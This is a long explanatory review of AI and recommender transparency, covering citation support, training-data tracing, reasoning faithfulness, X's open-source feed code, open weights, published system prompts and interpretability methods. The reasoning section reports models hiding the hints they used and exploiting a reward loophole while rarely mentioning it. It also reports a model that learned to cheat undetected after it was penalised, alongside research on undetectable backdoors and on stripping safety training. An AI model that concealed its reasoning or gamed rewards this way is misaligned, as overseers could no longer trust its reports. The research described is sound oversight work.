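
Better models and more searching don't necessarily produce answers that are better supported by their links. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, AI Overviews became more accurate when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links rose from 37% to 56%. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the lack of support.

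In one of the health answers, Google told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that instruction. How well the links supported an overview was unrelated to its score on criteria written by physicians, and overviews without links scored about the same as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mainly from its training, or may write the answer first and then look for pages that fit. Their data can't show which is true, but in either case the links would not show how Gemini reached the answer.

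When Amani and colleagues scored individual claims, however, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factuality if the nearest link supported them and 2.84 if no retrieved page did. A supported claim therefore seems somewhat more reliable, even if a well-supported answer isn't. They also found that between 14% and 53% of all claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok matched pages the chatbot had retrieved but never cited, so someone who checked every link would still miss those sources.

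Few people check the links a chatbot provides. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), a comment piece for the trade publication Press Gazette, Richard Reeves reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Citations can help people who look at them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about a dataset and links each claim to the analysis behind it. In two experiments with 90 people each, citations made correct claims seem more accurate when the chatbot was always right, and made wrong claims seem less accurate when it sometimes erred. However, those links led directly to the relevant evidence, which is easier to check than a long web page.

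Citations can also reveal patterns across many answers that no single answer would show. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Accuracy was also lowest in Hindi, at 79%.

### Matches and causes in the training data

Web links can show the source only of what a chatbot looked up. To trace the rest of an answer, researchers have to search the text the model learned from, which most companies keep secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches this data in seconds.

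OLMoTrace looks for stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. The search is quick because the developers indexed the text in advance. The tool keeps the longest matches, drops those made of common words and retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match. It lists the documents most relevant to the conversation first. A user can click on a highlighted phrase to read where it appeared.

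OLMoTrace can show that a phrase in a chatbot's answer exists in the training data, but not that the matching document caused the answer. Thousands of documents may contain the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and removing the one on the screen would almost certainly not change the answer. The tool's developers warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. The matches are useful for finding out whether a striking line in a poem is a copy, or where a false claim might have come from.

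Influence functions address the causal question. Koh and Liang introduced them to modern machine learning in 2017, as a way to estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. Training again without each example would be a more direct test, but nobody can afford to do that for billions of documents. For a language model the estimate has roughly this form:

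influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(example)

Here g(example) is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would most increase the probability of the training example, and g(answer) is the corresponding direction for the answer. H describes how much a change in each direction would worsen the model's fit to the training data as a whole. The influence is positive if learning the example pushed the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable, and negative if it pushed them the other way.

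For a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one example, a model said it didn't want to be shut down. The most influential training passages for a small model mostly shared words with the answer, while those for the largest model shared themes such as survival, so a search for identical phrases could not have found them.

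In 2024, Chang and colleagues at Google compared their influence method with ordinary keyword search on simple facts. The influence method was best at finding training examples that changed the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential examples only taught the model what kind of answer fits, such as a typical name. Keyword search is therefore more useful to a user who wants to verify an answer, and the influence estimate to a developer who wants to know why the model gave it.

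### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the most direct explanation available. To test whether this reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer, researchers first ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. They then ask it again with a hint added, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

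In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always A. The models began to favour A, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the pattern and instead argued for A on other grounds. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason not to treat a model's account of itself as evidence.

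Models trained to reason at length are better at disclosing what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length was not a sign of honesty. Developers have since replaced both models, and these rates don't carry over to their successors.

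The same researchers trained models on tasks with a planted loophole that earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This suggests that finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is only weak evidence that the model reached its answer legitimately.

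A model's written reasoning may still be worth reading, because hints like these are easy to use without writing anything down, while a complicated deception is harder to plan that way. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025 with hints that took real work to decode, and the models almost always showed that work in their reasoning. Also in 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model watch for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. Reasoning can therefore help detect planned cheating even when it doesn't reliably show why a model chose an answer.

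Training could remove this advantage. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Korbak and colleagues (2025), who work at several companies and institutes, therefore urged developers to measure how informative the reasoning is and to avoid training that makes it less so. Chatbot users may also never see the full reasoning. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, for example, showed them only a summary. The model wrote the full text too, so checking it against what happened inside the model requires a separate study of its internal activity.

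### Logs of tools and sources

Anbalagan and colleagues at Amazon Web Services propose Filtered Decision Logs for chatbots that use tools such as databases and search engines. The software records what each tool returned instead of relying on the model's own account. It scores each result by how closely it matches the answer and the reasoning, then shows the user a ranked list with a short rationale. The user can then exclude a source and run the question again.

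To compare texts, the software turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. The standard score is

score = 0.4 × similarity to the answer + 0.3 × average similarity to the reasoning steps + 0.2 × share of reasoning steps that are similar enough + 0.1 × directness

Directness is 1 if no reasoning steps are linked to the result, and falls as their number grows. When there are none, the two middle terms are zero and the software raises the weights on similarity and directness to 0.8 and 0.2. This happened in the paper's main example, where a chatbot advises a fictional mathematics student on a career. The student's social media profile had a similarity of 0.68 to the answer and a directness of 1, so it scored 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.74, the highest of five sources. The chatbot had recommended work as a policy analyst, but it recommended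 data science when it didn't have the profile.

Anbalagan and colleagues repeated this test in three invented scenarios. They removed the top source, asked the question again and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. Then they did the same with the bottom source.

| Scenario | Similarity without the top source | Similarity without the bottom source |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | 0.72 | 0.91 |
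| Investment advice | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Trip to Tokyo | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The answer changed more without the top source every time, which is encouraging but not strong evidence. The tools returned fixed, made-up data, and the only model tested was Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024. Anbalagan and colleagues didn't measure how much an answer changes by chance, because they didn't repeat the original run with all the tools in place. They also used the same kind of text similarity to rank the sources and to check the ranking. A source whose wording fills the answer will rank high, and the answer will look different without it even if the advice is the same.

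Small differences in score mean even less. In the investment scenario, the four sources scored 0.70, 0.68, 0.67 and 0.66, and the paper concludes that company finances and economic conditions drove the advice, not hype in the news. But the paper also states that the scores measure similarity, not causation, so they can't support that conclusion. Users can also exclude a source and run the question again, which is more convincing than the ranking because it tests the source's effect directly. This works like the counterfactual explanations of a feed, except that a user can try it without retraining anything.

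The user trial was also modest. Fifty people, half AI or software professionals and half computing students, used the prototype in all three scenarios. They were then asked for a thumbs up or down on whether the ranked evidence had helped them "understand and trust" the recommendation, and 46 gave a thumbs up. The trial had no comparison group, and this single question doesn't separate understanding from trust or test either of them. Anbalagan and colleagues call the trial formative and plan a controlled study. A useful one would include some bad recommendations and test whether people with the log reject more of them than people without it.

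### What users want to know about their data

A log of sources could also show users which stored facts about them went into an answer. It would not show where those facts go next, which many users ask about. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who use chatbots and similar tools, and had 20 of them sketch the notices they would like to see. Nine of the 21 wanted to know who could access their data, and eight of those nine worried about unknown third parties. Five asked what the tools store, train on or infer about them, and one of these five wanted to know whether that included political affiliation and income.

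Most had tried to find out. Fifteen had consulted official documents, usually by skimming them, and two of these had asked an AI tool for a summary. But eight doubted that such information was credible, and a few doubted that the privacy settings worked. One told ChatGPT to disregard earlier sessions and complained, "I can't really tell whether it did or not." Without information they trusted, people relied on rough signs such as a tool's popularity, which ten took as evidence that it was secure. Three had cut back on some tools or given them up, including one who stopped logging in to ChatGPT after other users' chats appeared in Google's search results.

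The study included 21 people, all recruited through one online panel, so it can't be used to estimate how common these views are. It is useful for its detail about what people asked for. Participants generally wanted a short summary before choosing a tool and finer controls afterwards, such as permission to use data for one session only. Eight wanted an explanation of what a setting does before it takes effect. Some sketched a permanent label showing whether the company was training on their conversations.

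Users of such a label still have to trust what the company says. Four participants asked for independent evaluations instead. One imagined a website with audits of every company and a chart comparing them, and another suggested certification like that used for organic food, involving both the government and accredited private bodies.

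## What does publishing the code or the model reveal?

A company can publish its software instead of describing it. Readers can then check what the code contains, though they may still have to trust that the company runs the same code. X has published more of its recommender than any other large social network, so it is the best case for judging how useful such a release is.

### What X has released

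In March 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, published much of the code behind its "For You" feed on GitHub. Elon Musk, who had bought the company five months earlier, said that anyone could now work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Some of the material was easy to read. The value model gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the author of the original post then engaged with it. The code also multiplied the scores of posts from subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid tier, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that Twitter had advertised priority for subscribers' replies but not this boost for their ordinary posts.

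Even these numbers were easy to misread. A post whose score doubles may jump to the top of a feed or may stay too low for anyone to see. The Knight First Amendment Institute therefore warned that subscribers' reach could have grown by less than a factor of 2 or more than a factor of 4, and that only Twitter could know. One critic quoted by Fortune (2023) dismissed the published code as "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* found no sign that the code was fake but called it highly redacted.

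In January 2026 X published a second, rewritten system. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released. Phoenix uses a user's past likes, replies and other actions to predict the probabilities of 15 responses to each candidate post. X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the model now learns from users' behaviour much of what engineers used to specify. The 2023 ranker was also a neural network that predicted responses, but people had chosen much of its input.

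The code X released in January contained the formula for combining the predictions but not its weights, which X withheld "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The release also left out the trained model. PPC Land (2026) found nothing in it on how X ranks advertisements, although Musk had promised to include that code and to publish a new release every four weeks.

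The next release that X describes came on 15 May, almost four months later. It added code for placing ads and classifying posts, and a miniature, two-layer Phoenix in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders could now run the whole process, from finding candidate posts to ranking them. They could check, for instance, that a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are in the batch. But the miniature's predictions differ from the full model's, so nobody can use it to find out what X shows its users.

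X published the value model's weights on 13 August, along with the code it uses to train Phoenix. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the weights, which include these:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
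| Report | −234 |

Readers soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a comment to the code to correct them. The weights multiply the probabilities predicted for one viewer, not the number of people who have liked or reported the post. According to X, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The like adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts 234 × 0.00005, or about 0.012. If both weights were the same size as the like's, the report would barely change the score.

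The August code also contains many hand-written rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, describes several. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. If two people follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. X's claim to have removed hand-made features can therefore be true only of the ranking model, not of the feed as a whole.

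X argues that it is better to publish even a flawed system than to keep it secret. Musk admitted in January that the algorithm was "dumb", but said that people could at least watch the company improve it and that no other social media company allowed this. In August, Social Media Today reported, X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether a platform limits their reach. It also began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels that might have reduced the visibility of their posts over the past month. Those labels are probably more useful than the code to someone who suspects that X is hiding their posts, because the code contains the rules but doesn't show how they applied to any one account.

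### What an audit of the code found

A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had examined source code, and that audit wasn't of a recommender. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, studied how much an outsider can learn from a recommender's source code. They examined X's older repository, last updated in September 2025, not the one X opened in January 2026.

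The older code runs to about 615,000 lines. Instead of reading it from the beginning, Bekavac and Mayer started at the finished feed and followed each decision back to the rule, model or data behind it. They set aside any code that the feed's pipeline never calls, and sorted the rest into four classes:

| Class | What X released | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
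| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in use | The discount for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A call to a private model or service | Grok's labels for spam |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways into feeds |

One example follows how X ranks a paying subscriber's reply for a user who doesn't follow that subscriber. The published code shows the age limit, but the subscriber's paid status comes from a private database, and a private model called Navi predicts 15 responses. The formula then combines these predictions using weights that are all zero in the published code, because X sets the real values elsewhere. Two discounts then reduce the score, one because the post is a reply and one because it comes from an account the user doesn't follow. Unless X has changed the defaults, they leave the post with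 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score. If X has switched them on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. An outsider can learn the order of the steps from the code, but very little about how much each one matters.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 "dead-ends", points where code that the feed uses depends on something X didn't release. The missing pieces include the ranking models, the real weights, and the prompts and definitions behind Grok's labels. Without them, nobody could tell which responses X rewards or how a post gets the label "spam". A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. For example, Bekavac and Mayer mention a "safety blocklist" in Meta's AI agent Muse that included nytimes.com, bbc.com and apnews.com.

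The audit found details that outsiders would have struggled to discover by watching the feed. The code no longer contained explicit boosts for paying accounts, but it still passed each author's paid status to the ranking model, which might raise or lower a post's score because of it. Grok could also label every post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that relied on it. The code can record how many posts of each kind a particular user receives. This logging is off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell whether X had turned it on.

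A label's presence in the code doesn't show that it affects the ranking, and even experts can mistake one for the other. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes the researcher Gregor Wiedemann as saying that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The 2023 code did label posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans, but Twitter's engineers said that they used these labels only to collect statistics. The code alone couldn't show whether that was true.

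Outdated code causes similar mistakes. The 2025 update left in place three old pipelines that the feed no longer used. These pipelines referred to 36 settings that the release no longer defined, including 17 weights from the 2023 ranker. If Bekavac and Mayer hadn't checked which code the feed still calls, they would have reported gaps in pipelines that X had apparently retired.

X didn't keep the older repository up to date. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that the public code would reflect substantial improvements. Bekavac and Mayer counted two substantive updates after that, in July 2023 and September 2025. Social Media Today's complaint that X never updated the code is therefore fair, though slightly overstated.

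The newer repository seems to have done better since August. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model, describes several changes to the weights. Between August and the latest release covered, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72, and the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 times a like to 79, although Mick reads the new "not interested" weight as a heavier penalty. Frequent releases make such comparisons possible, but they also make it easy to draw the wrong conclusion from one changed number.

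### Why the code doesn't predict the feed

Two copies of the same ranking code will produce different feeds if they are trained on different records of behaviour. The main objection to the January release was therefore that it lacked the trained model. "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model," Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social media platforms at the University of Graz, told Engadget. The miniature released in May only partly addresses this objection. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said such releases give a "pretense" of transparency because people think they can audit the system when they can't.

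Wiedemann argues that a bias can now exist entirely in the trained model. If angry posts attract more replies, a model trained to predict replies will learn to promote them, even if the code contains no rule about anger. Bekavac and Mayer cite good evidence for part of this, a randomised experiment on X in which ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to other groups. Wiedemann goes further and claims that Musk uses this effect to give the platform a right-wing slant, but neither the code nor the trained model could prove that intent.

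Even with the full model, an outsider trying to reproduce a user's ranking on X would need the posts available at that moment, the user's history and the settings X applied to that user, who may be part of an experiment. Those inputs also change as users and creators adapt to the ranking. At best, an outsider can use the code to calculate how X would rank a known set of posts for a known user at one moment.

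Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. In July 2026, Musk promised to publish the whole codebase after a security review and to let third parties check it against the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that similar offers had fallen short before. The August release wasn't the whole codebase. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists among the omissions Phoenix's trained weights, the prompts for the AI that classifies posts, and the ads auction. For a serious check, reviewers could take a random sample of real requests, feed the recorded inputs into the published code together with the production model, and see whether the same posts came out in the same order.

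### Open weights and fully open models

For a language model, the code is even less informative, because almost all of the model's behaviour comes from its weights. Companies therefore call a model "open" when they publish the weights, often without the training data. xAI did this with Grok-1 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did it with its reasoning model R1 in 2025. For its OLMo models, the Allen Institute also publishes the training data, training code, logs and hundreds of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code and a detailed description of the data, but not always the data itself.

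| What outsiders get | What they can test |
|---|---|
| The chatbot only | The answers of the current version, including the effects of hidden instructions and filters |
| The weights | The behaviour of one fixed version, its exact probabilities for each token, and the effects of changing its instructions or training it further |
| The weights, data, code and training records | Where a behaviour came from, when it appeared, and whether it still appears after different training |

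Outsiders who have a model's weights can test the model separately from the product built around it. DeepSeek's chatbot avoided topics that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and sometimes deleted an answer it had begun. When Wired ran the model outside DeepSeek's app in 2025, some of the censorship disappeared, so the app had caused it. The rest remained, so it came from training. Someone with only the app could not have told the two apart. The weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, but they may not find everything. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the trainer of certain simple models can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights.

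With the training data, outsiders can also check whether a model that does well on an exam was trained on the questions. Checkpoints let them rerun part of the training with one thing changed. The research group EleutherAI did this in 2023 with Pythia, another fully open family of models. It resumed training from a late checkpoint after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. The new version gave less stereotyped answers on a test of gender bias. This tested cause and effect directly, while the influence estimates used on closed models can only approximate such a test. But Pythia's largest model had 12 billion parameters, and few outsiders could afford the same experiment on one of today's largest models.

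### Published system prompts

System prompts are much easier to read than weights, and the users, developers and policymakers Smith and colleagues surveyed all wanted to see more of them. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after the chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The company blamed the replies on an unauthorised change to the prompt.

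Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Readers of the published prompt quickly found a line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and they could see when xAI removed it. But xAI later said the cause was instead an update that had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours, including one to tell it like it is without fear of offending people. Outsiders had found a plausible cause in the published prompt, but they couldn't tell from it which instructions were active at the time.

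Companies also leave out parts of the prompts they publish. In 2025, leaked versions of Claude's prompt contained long instructions for using tools such as web search that were missing from the version Anthropic had published. Businesses that build chatbots on another company's model write their own prompts and rarely share them. Even a complete prompt doesn't include stored facts about the user, text from web pages, or behavior the model learned in training, which can outweigh any instruction.

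Outsiders can still test what a line in a published prompt does. Many companies sell programmers access to their models without the prompt they usually add. A tester can add the published prompt, ask a few hundred questions, then delete one sentence from the prompt and ask the same questions again. If the answers change by more than they do between two identical runs, the sentence affects the answers, at least in that setting.

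### What release costs

The most obvious risk of publishing ranking rules is that people will use them to manipulate the ranking. *x-algo*, a toolkit built from X's May code, scores and rewrites posts to increase their reach. After the January release, a thread of advice on increasing reach drew more than 350,000 views, though Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had published. The August weights are more useful to people seeking reach because they show that X counts a copied link 40 times as much as a like with the same predicted probability.

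They can't set that probability, however, and X can respond. According to Mick, X has introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that if a post is labelled as fishing for replies, predicted replies don't count towards its ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active, because the final switch isn't in the public code.

The danger also depends on which details the company publishes. A spammer who knows the exact score at which a filter acts can adjust posts until they fall just below it. X seems to have had this in mind in August, when it replaced several cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99, according to *What's missing*. The value model's weights are less dangerous to publish. X's conduct supports this, since it withheld them for security reasons in January but published them seven months later.

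For generative models, the more serious risk is misuse. People who download the weights can train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't monitor them or take the model back. Gade and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could undo the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Users can also run the model without the system prompt and filters in the company's app. The risk grows with the model's abilities, so a release that was reasonable for Grok-1 might not be for a much stronger model.

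Trade secrets are a stronger reason to refuse publication than to refuse all disclosure. If a company published its production ranking model, a competitor could copy it, and a model trained on individual behaviour might also reveal things about users. Both risks are much smaller when a reviewer works on the company's premises or through a secure connection. Bekavac and Mayer treat their 13 dead-ends as a list of things such a reviewer should ask for. For example, a reviewer with access to X's unpublished model could test whether paying for X still increases reach by scoring the same posts with the author's paid status switched on and off.

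X could safely publish some of the requested information, such as a list of which parts of the code are in use and releases dated to match changes to the live system. Without these, reviewers may be studying a version that X has already replaced. Reviewers also have to be independent, because if the company chooses them and decides what they may report, the public still has to take the company's word.

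## What can be read from inside a model?

Someone with full access to a trained model still has to work out what its numbers do. Interpretability researchers usually start with the vectors that represent users and items in a recommender, or the vectors that a language model computes as it processes a text.

### Tastes as lists of numbers

Many recommenders learn a vector (a list of numbers) for each user and each item. They predict a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers by adjusting them until the dot products fit what people have watched, clicked or rated. The method is common in candidate generation because a computer can quickly search millions of item vectors for the ones that score highest with a given user.

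In an invented film recommender, each vector has two numbers, and the first happens to track comedy and the second action. The last column of the table shows the same vectors after a rotation, which makes the first number 0.6 × comedy + 0.8 × action and the second 0.6 × action − 0.8 × comedy.

| | Comedy and action | After the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| User | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Film A | (1, 2) | (2.2, 0.4) |
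| Film B | (2, −1) | (0.4, −2.2) |
| Score of film A | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 4 |
| Score of film B | 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 2.2 = 3 |

Both versions give every film the same score. Training depends only on the scores, so it doesn't favour the version whose numbers match qualities a person would recognise. There are infinitely many rotations, and hardly any of them produce numbers that match such qualities.

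Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by restricting the model so that its numbers keep a meaning, but *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that such models often predict less well. Methods that explain individual recommendations, such as SHAP, typically leave the meaning of the vectors' dimensions unexplained.

### Sparse autoencoders

The most popular tool for finding nameable factors is now the sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the vectors of the first. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. In its basic form it has an encoding step, a decoding step and a loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

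a = ReLU(W_encᵀ(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec a + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

Here x is the original vector of d numbers, and b is a learned offset that the autoencoder subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. W_enc is a table of learned numbers with one column for each of N features, where N is usually much larger than d. Multiplying by W_enc gives each feature a score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. The result, a, records how active each feature is. W_dec also has one column per feature, and each column is the direction its feature stands for. Adding up the active directions gives the reconstruction x̂. In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction, ‖a‖₁ is the sum of all the activities, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises those activities.

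Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every vector, and few of them would mean anything. Suppose a film has the vector (1.2, 1.6) in the comedy-and-action version above, and the autoencoder has three features: comedy (1, 0), action (0, 1) and buddy-cop film (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild this vector exactly from 1.2 units of comedy and 1.6 of action, or from 2 units of buddy-cop film. The activities add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty favours the single, more specific feature.

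Many newer autoencoders set a hard limit on the number of active features instead. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which applies the method to a recommender, keeps only the K most active features for each vector and sets the others to zero. With the same three encoding directions, no offset and K = 1, the film gets 1.2 for comedy, 1.6 for action and 2 for buddy-cop film, so only the buddy-cop feature stays active. Because of this limit, the loss doesn't need the penalty. *Opening the Black Box* replaces it with an auxiliary term, which autoencoders of this type usually use to revive features that never become active.

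The autoencoder doesn't name its features. A person or a language model has to look at the items that activate a feature most and guess what they share, and the guess can be wrong. A feature that responds to 1990s comedies might stand for the comedies, or for whatever people in their forties watch. One way to check is to change the feature and see how the recommendations change. *Opening the Black Box* does this for popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular. It creates artificial users who like only popular or only obscure items, finds the features that differ most between the two groups, and adjusts those features to give obscure items more exposure. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) similarly uses features to steer recommendations. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) treats a user's vector as a sum of readable patterns of behaviour.

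Companies may adopt sparse vectors to save space rather than for transparency. Vančura and Alves (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, trained a production-grade recommender to use them from the start, without a separate autoencoder. The vectors shrank by a factor of 10 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of 100 with a loss of 2.5%. Each dimension also provides a list of the items that use it, and these lists form recognisable groups. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) cites a live test of sparse vectors in a recommender with around 100 million items, so the method isn't limited to small datasets.

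Sparse vectors also make a score easy to break down. A dot product is a sum with one term per dimension, and here most of the terms are zero, so an engineer can see which few dimensions put an item on the list. The invented video feed had a table of contributions like this, which real ranking models lack. The breakdown covers only the stage that uses the dot product. In Vančura and Alves's work, that stage was candidate generation, so the breakdown would not explain the final order.

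### Features in a language model

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on these activations with the same equations. Anthropic (2023) did this with a very small model that had 512 neurons, the units that do much of the computing inside a layer. Researchers scored how well they could interpret each neuron on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. The autoencoder's features, including one for God, were much easier to interpret.

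The usual explanation for the unreadable neurons was superposition, the idea that a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 then responds to both cats and chairs, so nobody could interpret it without looking at the other neurons.

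Being able to read a feature doesn't prove that the model uses it. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also produce features that look meaningful, because some of the structure comes from the text itself. To show that the model uses a feature, researchers have to link it to the output and then alter it.

### Tracing an answer to its cause

Circuit tracing looks for the chain of features that leads from a prompt to an answer. Researchers run the prompt, record the active features and estimate how much each one contributed to the score of the answer's first token:

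contribution of a feature ≈ its activity × change in the score per unit of activity

If a feature has an activity of 3 and each unit of activity adds 0.5 to the score, the feature contributes about 1.5. A single backward pass through the network gives the effect per unit for all features at once. The same calculation links features in earlier layers to features in later ones. Removing the weak links leaves a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer.

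The graph is a hypothesis, because the calculation assumes that the effects of small changes scale up proportionally. Researchers test it by turning a feature off, or swapping it for another, and running the model again.

In the best-known example, from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The model might have learned that Dallas and Austin often appear together, or it might have worked out the state first. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the word "Austin". It also showed a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so both explanations were partly right.

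The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, but left the prompt about Dallas unchanged. The model answered Sacramento, and with Georgia features it answered Atlanta. If it had relied only on an association between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features would have made no difference. The intermediate step was therefore a cause of the answer, although the written answer never mentioned Texas.

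Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how a model answers the same kind of question, without training a second network to do so. They found small sets of neurons that handled single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting those neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the result.

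It is possible to control a model's answer without understanding it. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about the small open model Gemma-2-2B, also finds small groups of neurons with large effects, and compares them with randomly chosen neurons to rule out chance. Its author is fairly confident that such groups exist, but less confident that people can read them or that the result applies to other tasks and models.

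Tracing is also slow and often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. They traced a more readable substitute that imitates the model, so the graph left out anything the substitute failed to copy. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a long answer about their health can't yet get a graph like the one for Dallas.

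### Are neurons readable after all?

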